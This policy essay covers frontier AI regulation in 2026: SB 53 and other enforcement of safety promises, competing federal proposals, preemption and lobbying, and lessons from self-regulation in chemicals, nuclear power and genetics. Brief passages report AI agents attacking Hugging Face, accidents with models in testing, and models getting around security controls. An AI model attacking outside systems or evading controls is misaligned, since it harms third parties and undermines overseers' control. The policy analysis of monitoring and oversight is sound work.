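| EU AI Act | Fennick did not adequately reduce systemic risk | Up to $60 million, and removal from the European market | Other safeguards were good enough |
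| Federal Trade Commission | The promise misled customers about something that mattered to them | An order, then large fines for breaking it | It clearly withdrew the promise before customers bought |
| California consumer law | Much the same | Up to $2,500 per violation | Much the same |
| Securities law | The documents were misleading when investors bought, and they lost money | Compensation for the investors | It meant the promise when it made it |

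The SB 53 fine for one violation is one-fortieth of what Fennick gained by launching early. California's older consumer law could cost Fennick far more. If 100,000 Californians subscribed after reading the promise and a court counted each subscription as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, although a judge could set a much lower one.

Fennick could try to escape SB 53 by having its board delete the promise the night before the launch. The act gives it 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so customers might learn of the change weeks after the model came out. But if Fennick left the old promise on its sales page in the meantime, the consumer protection authorities would have a stronger case against it. To be safe under both laws, it would have to announce beforehand that it was dropping the promise.

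Investors are unlikely to help much. If the early launch raises Fennick's share price, they have no loss to recover, even though the public faces a greater danger.

None of these routes would reliably stop the launch. The EU could remove the model afterwards, but only from its own market, and the AI Office would first have to establish that Fennick's safeguards were inadequate. A broken promise would be useful evidence because it would show what Fennick had recently considered necessary.

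### Whether companies will promise less

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two such documents can put what it is sure of achieving in the compliance framework and its ambitions in the voluntary policy, where a failure may not break SB 53. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also replaced its commitment to pause. The timing is weaker evidence of the law's influence, since Anthropic's published reasons concerned its rivals.

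Companies also retreat from promises that nobody can enforce. OpenAI removed its military ban in 2024 and Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025, before any of these laws applied to them. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier developers are quietly retreating from safety commitments. Most of this may be due to competition and money rather than the law.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. A small promise that a company keeps can be more useful than a larger one it breaks, and customers can at least plan around a modest commitment that a state will enforce.

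The objection becomes more serious as fines rise. A fine of $1 million will hardly affect whether Fennick makes a promise or keeps an inconvenient one. A fine of $100 million would make Fennick keep a promise it had already made, but its lawyers would advise it not to make one in the first place.

A law that enforces only a company's own promises also treats careful companies worse than careless ones. If Ostrow, Fennick's rival, released an equally dangerous model with no classifier and had never promised one, SB 53 might let California fine Fennick but not Ostrow. Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem with internal risk assessments. If a company has to report its results but no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it can avoid bad results by assessing risks less thoroughly.

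The remedy is to require some safeguards regardless of what a company has promised. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk would apply to Ostrow as well as Fennick, even if Ostrow promised nothing. So would OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53, which would require every developer it covered to monitor models in training.

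## The companies and the fight over a US federal law

Congress could regulate frontier developers nationwide and preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress for binding rules, while the White House preferred voluntary ones. By early December Congress had passed no frontier safety law.

### Anthropic's proposals of June and November

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, argues that disclosure is no longer enough. Its proposed rules would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that had spent $1.5 billion on AI research but sold nothing would be covered, although most of California's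 rules would not apply to it.

Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the results. The government could "block or deter" a dangerous release, with fines that depend on worldwide revenue and rise for repeat offences.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares this with how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A government agency could do the testing, or private firms could do it under government inspection. Amodei accepts that regulators often know too little to make good rules, and says this is why Anthropic asked only for disclosure while the risks were still vague. Axios judged at the time, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that the company's ideas went "far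 beyond" anything Washington was seriously considering.

On 30 November Amodei went further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the new essay asks Congress to require:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with a government power to block unsafe models;
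- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer;
- a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The June plan dealt mainly with releases, whereas the November one would also let the government stop training and internal use. That change is sensible, because the worst accidents of the summer involved models that companies were still testing. The speed limit would also be stricter than Anthropic's own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next one, while Anthropic now waits 14. Over six generations, the legal wait would total 360 to 540 days, compared with 84 under Anthropic's rule.

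The main danger in this plan is the power to block models, because an administration that shut Anthropic out over a contract term could also find a reason to hold back its next model. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, and in June he asked for protection against "political favoritism". Those safeguards would help, but the D.C. Circuit has shown how readily a court may defer when the government invokes national security.

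### OpenAI's changing position

Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 he was still urging Congress to reject such a requirement and to fund testing instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

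The same view shapes OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a framework dated 2 June. OpenAI released it as its own proposal in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Under the framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to deploy the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

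Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the framework clause by clause in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan argues that the deadline weakens the rule most when the evaluator is busiest. If CAISI had enough staff to finish four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted nine models, five could go on sale without a finished evaluation. Developers would then have little reason to want CAISI well funded. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission.

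The case for OpenAI's design is that it would prevent officials from keeping a model off the market for political reasons, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. An unfavorable evaluation would still warn customers, and courts could use it as evidence if the model later hurt somebody. These safeguards are good enough for most harms but much less convincing for an engineered epidemic, which no lawsuit can undo.

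OpenAI asked for more as the year went on. On 9 September it called for mandatory monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gates that a model can fail sound like the approval Altman rejected in June, though much depends on who decides whether a model has passed.

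Six days later OpenAI backed the independent audits in a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The June framework had already asked for yearly audits, so the new step was endorsing a particular bill, though CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that by November OpenAI was preparing a campaign for mandatory "speed limits".

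The two companies still disagree about what role states should have. OpenAI favours "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress then adopts and makes exclusive. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that states should not take on national security risks or highly technical reviews, because federal experts have the staff and the classified information. Amodei replies, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law.

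### The other companies and the case against new rules

Google told the White House in 2025 that it wanted federal legislation to replace differing state rules on frontier models. Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, but his AI company later sued the state over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. The executives disagree about regulation much as they did about pacing. Hassabis favours a standards body, Musk prefers checks by rival labs, and Zuckerberg and Huang would let each company manage its own risks.

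Opponents of regulation have a reasonable argument, though it applies more to detailed technical standards than to incident reporting or outside access. As Khan points out, there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, so a law could force developers to pass tests that measure the wrong thing. Agencies are slow to correct such mistakes, and Chinese developers would not have to wait for the corrections. Incident reporting and outside access would help officials learn what to measure.

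### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal safety rules. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress.

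Legislators then began to offer safety rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

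On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from that draft. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it, based on a Reuters report.

| Proposal | Main duties | Can the government block a model? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November | Risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed | Yes, including during training | Mostly free to go further |
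| OpenAI, June | CAISI evaluation before release, yearly audits | No | Overridden on frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size | The sponsors' summary lists no such power | One national standard |
| Senate draft, September | A duty of care | Yes | Overridden |

Preemption could leave a gap in enforcement. Congress can override state laws on the day a federal law takes effect, but Khan expects that developing federal tests and training assessors will take years. California could therefore lose its power to fine a company while CAISI is still hiring. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system is running.

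The Senate bill never got that far. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as all that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the Senate talks had broken down, the same day that Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord.

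### The president and the new Congress

Trump's two main steps on frontier models in 2026 were an executive order in June, which set up voluntary testing, and the September accord. The order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, but OpenAI preferred the civilian CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

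President Trump's language about AI changed more than his administration's policy did. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These statements are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or very light, and the administration has so far proposed no binding ones for frontier developers.

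At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objects that the list of traits would make some of today's AI illegal. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban addresses the same danger as Amodei's speed limit, but Amodei would allow AI to help build its successors after a wait.

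Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, and that some Republicans might now cooperate on safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate if everyone is present, and Democrats cannot reach that number alone. They could attach safety rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to reject, though he could demand preemption in return. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

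### Who paid for the campaigns

The largest industry-backed campaign group, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group says it wants one national framework. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

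On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise at least $50 million. All these figures date from before the general election campaign, so the final totals were probably higher.

Brockman's donations were his own, not OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI presented the RAISE Act as a model for the country within months of its president helping to fund a campaign against the act's author. A person can consistently want a federal standard and oppose state ones, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill would probably give more weight to the advertisements than to the policy paper.

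The money does not seem to have achieved much. The newsletter *Transformer* judged after the election that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. VandeHei and Allen noted that Meta was already strengthening its ties with Democrats before the vote.

### Whether the companies moved legislation

The companies' best-documented influence comes from the safety frameworks they wrote before any law required them. California's law built on these frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would extend similar duties nationwide. OpenAI's federal framework also draws openly on the state laws. The companies therefore provided much of the model for the proposed federal rules, including the idea that each developer should write its own framework.

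It is harder to show that the companies' public appeals in 2026 changed a bill. The Great American AI Act draft appeared two days after OpenAI's framework and overlaps with it, for example on incident reporting. The draft is 269 pages, too long to have been written in two days, so the published framework cannot be the source, although the company may have talked to the sponsors earlier. OpenAI endorsed four state bills on 9 September, but California's governor had already signed two of them the day before.

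Amodei's essay has a similar timing problem, because it came out on 12 September, two days after Gold reported that the Senate bill was gaining momentum. It may have added to the pressure that Hawley and Blumenthal used, but it did not start the talks.

There is a stronger case that Anthropic's June proposal influenced the Senate draft. When the company asked for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios found nothing like it under serious consideration. Three months later, Senate negotiators had put such a power in their draft. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, which could by itself explain why senators wanted the power. Telling the two explanations apart would require a drafting memo, shared wording or a senator's own account, and none is public. Legislators have also cited the companies in support of rules. Josh Gottheimer, for example, cited the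 staff statement on pacing, which shows that he found it useful but not that it changed his mind.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

The critics who accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture could be right even if the rules he wants sound strict, because strict rules can hurt small companies far more than large ones. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, for example, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 10% from one earning $50 million. Anthropic's thresholds, however, would exempt the smaller developer unless it spent more than $1 billion on research.

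Capture can also happen less visibly, through the tests. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement with frontier developers, using data they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. If the companies shaped the tests, even a strict law could be weak in practice. Published methods and independent validation would reduce this risk without excluding the companies' expertise.

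The evidence so far is mixed on the charge that the companies are seeking protection. OpenAI's June framework fits the charge fairly well, since it would override state laws, let developers decide on each release and give the companies a role in designing the tests. OpenAI's later support for gates and speed limits fits less well. Anthropic asks for a waiting period several times longer than its own and wants states and courts to keep their powers, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to do. But it already gives evaluators access and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring these would be a greater burden on its rivals.

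The companies' private conduct would be better evidence. The charge would be stronger if their lobbyists tried to weaken the audits their executives praise, as Bores has accused OpenAI of doing in several states, or asked for lower thresholds when a small competitor was catching up. If a company kept supporting a bill after legislators removed the parts that helped it, that would count against the charge. The new Congress could test the charge by offering OpenAI the audits and gates it has asked for, without preemption.

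## How self-regulation worked in chemicals, nuclear power and genetics

Compliance with AI pledges is hard to judge because the pledges are recent and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Self-regulation has a much longer record in other fields. American geneticists agreed in 1974 to put off some experiments, nuclear power operators set up their own inspectorate in 1979, and chemical companies adopted a joint environmental code in 1989.

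### Self-regulation under a threat of law

Political scientists often argue that self-regulation works best in the "shadow of hierarchy", where a government is ready to impose its own rules if the voluntary ones fail. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules to encourage companies to adopt voluntary programmes. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, business scholar Andrew King concludes that effective programmes rely on this threat or on pressure from campaign groups, and often also on outside checks.

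Economists add a complication. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, companies clean up just enough to stop the public from fighting for a stricter law. Suppose an industry faces a one-in-two chance of a law requiring a 50% cut in pollution, and each percentage point costs it $1 million. If it does nothing, it can expect to pay $25 million. If it volunteers a 20% cut, and this lowers the chance of the law to one in ten, it can expect to pay

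20 + (0.1 × 30) = $23 million

Volunteering saves the industry money but lowers the expected cut in pollution from 25% to 23%. The public might still prefer the voluntary cut, because most of it is certain. If the chance of a law had been only 30%, doing nothing would have cost the industry $15 million on average, and it would not have volunteered a 20% cut even to remove the threat completely. A threat of law can therefore produce restraint, but probably less than the law itself would.

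### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

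The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but didn't specify what results companies should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel a persistent offender, but by the time of the study it had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often restricts how competitors may punish one another.

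King and Lenox tested the programme with the emissions data that US factories must report to the government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and between 130 and 160 of those firms were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

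Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, few firms joined or left during those years, so this stricter test relied on few cases. Neither test showed that membership helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise falling pollution even if the programme had caused none of the decline.

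The effect of joining Responsible Care is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. If those that struggle to cut pollution join to get advice, members will look bad even if the advice works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. In an example from their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, but the pressure does not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. The researchers could use such pressure to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins.

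The method assumes that a clean-up at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. If Dow's engineers passed on what they had learned, the comparison would tend to make the programme look better than it was. Even so, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis.

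Free-riding explains much of this. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a clean-up that improves the industry's reputation, and the improvement is worth $3 million, shared equally among 160 members. The company gets back less than $19,000. A giant such as DuPont might gain enough to pay anyway, but most members do better by letting others pay. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that poor performers have the most reason to join and that members can neglect their duties once they are in. Membership may even make a company perform worse, because outsiders can't distinguish it from cleaner members and campaigners put less pressure on it.

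The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data and found that membership made accidents less likely. Both findings could be true, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant and gets into the newspapers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company therefore has its own reasons to follow other companies' advice on preventing explosions.

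The association later tightened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). The poor results on pollution therefore count against the original design, but not necessarily against later versions. King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped improve the programme. That research was possible only because a law already required factories to disclose their emissions.

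### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By the end of the year, the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO now has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, according to its own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

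INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years. A full review involves 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other utilities, who examine maintenance, training and management and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. The plant gets a score from 1 to 5, and the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. INPO also reports the grades of all the plants at a conference of chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. A chief executive whose plant scores badly therefore has to face peers whose own businesses would suffer if it had an accident.

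A bad score also raises what a utility pays for insurance, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities set up for themselves. If a utility still does not respond, INPO can take the problem to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

INPO has no legal authority over its members, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a utility or close a plant. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO must make sure the NRC hears of any violation of federal rules that INPO finds. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessments, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

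Having few members would not have been enough on its own. With 22 members, the $1 million clean-up in the earlier example would still return only about $136,000 to the company that paid for it. But nuclear operators have a stronger private reason to be careful. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, an INPO executive told Camacho (2026) that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In INPO's early decades, regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less.

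The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since, and INPO reports far fewer unplanned shutdowns. Researchers can't easily tell how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The system has also missed serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, neither INPO nor the NRC prevented leaking acid from eating almost through the reactor's steel lid before workers discovered the damage in 2002.

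Confidentiality can also keep safety warnings from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. INPO argues, plausibly, that utilities would be less candid if the public could read its reports. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, although GAO found no sign in 1991 that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections.

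The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others thought it was too early to commit, and several had yet to build anything. The NRC also plans fewer inspections at existing plants, which its chair has justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends on the regulator, as Rees's argument suggests, fewer inspections could weaken the culture used to justify them.

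### Genetics: a pause of seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, after colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter urged caution about adding other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop, and most genetics research continued as before.

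About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how experiments with recombinant DNA should resume. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, while a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. The general pause had lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it.

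Several things made compliance likely. Few laboratories had the technique, and their leaders knew each other. Some of the letter's signers had invented the methods and would have been among the first to benefit from ignoring it. A scientist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would get little credit without publishing it, and publication would reveal the breach. The letter also called for the Asilomar meeting, so the pause had a planned next step. On the last evening of the meeting, lawyers warned the participants that they could be liable for accidents, which helped persuade some of the doubters.

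In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned the approach into detailed guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its federal grants. Private companies could ignore them, although many complied. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research. It passed none of them, and the NIH began to relax its rules as scientists became less worried.

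The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The case is better evidence that scientists will stop their experiments for a while when their peers ask them to.

### Which features made a difference

| | Chemicals, 1989–2001 | Nuclear power, since 1979 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 to 160 firms in a sample of about 1,500 | All US operators, now 22 members | A small number of laboratories |
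| Who could see a breach | Usually only the company | Other utilities, the insurer and the regulator | Other scientists, on publication |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong, since one accident threatens every plant | Strong, in a field that depends on public money |
| Outside sanction | None attached to the code | Closure, fines, higher insurance costs | Loss of grants, from 1976 |
| Result | No sign of lower emissions, but fewer accidents | Good record, with no comparison group | No known breach of the pause |

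All three groups had a shared reputation to protect, so this cannot explain why their results differed. Chemical companies also faced the threat of legislation, and Lenox notes that their association gave avoiding government intervention as one reason for self-regulation. But a new pollution law would have applied to careful and careless companies alike, so the threat gave each company little reason to do more than the others. The NRC, by contrast, can close one badly run plant without closing the rest. The calculation about the 20% cut treats an industry as a single decision-maker, so it better explains why a programme begins than whether its members follow it.

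King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and close enough to know what is happening. The nuclear industry had an inspectorate that knew the plants and a regulator that could punish them. Chemical companies had neither until their trade association brought in outside certifiers.

The 1974 pause held without any formal penalty, but it was short and little money was at stake. By early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood its status. They destroyed the results and started again with an approved one, and the public learned of the breach months later. The threat to their grants may have helped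 persuade them to start again, but it had not stopped them from using the DNA before it was certified.
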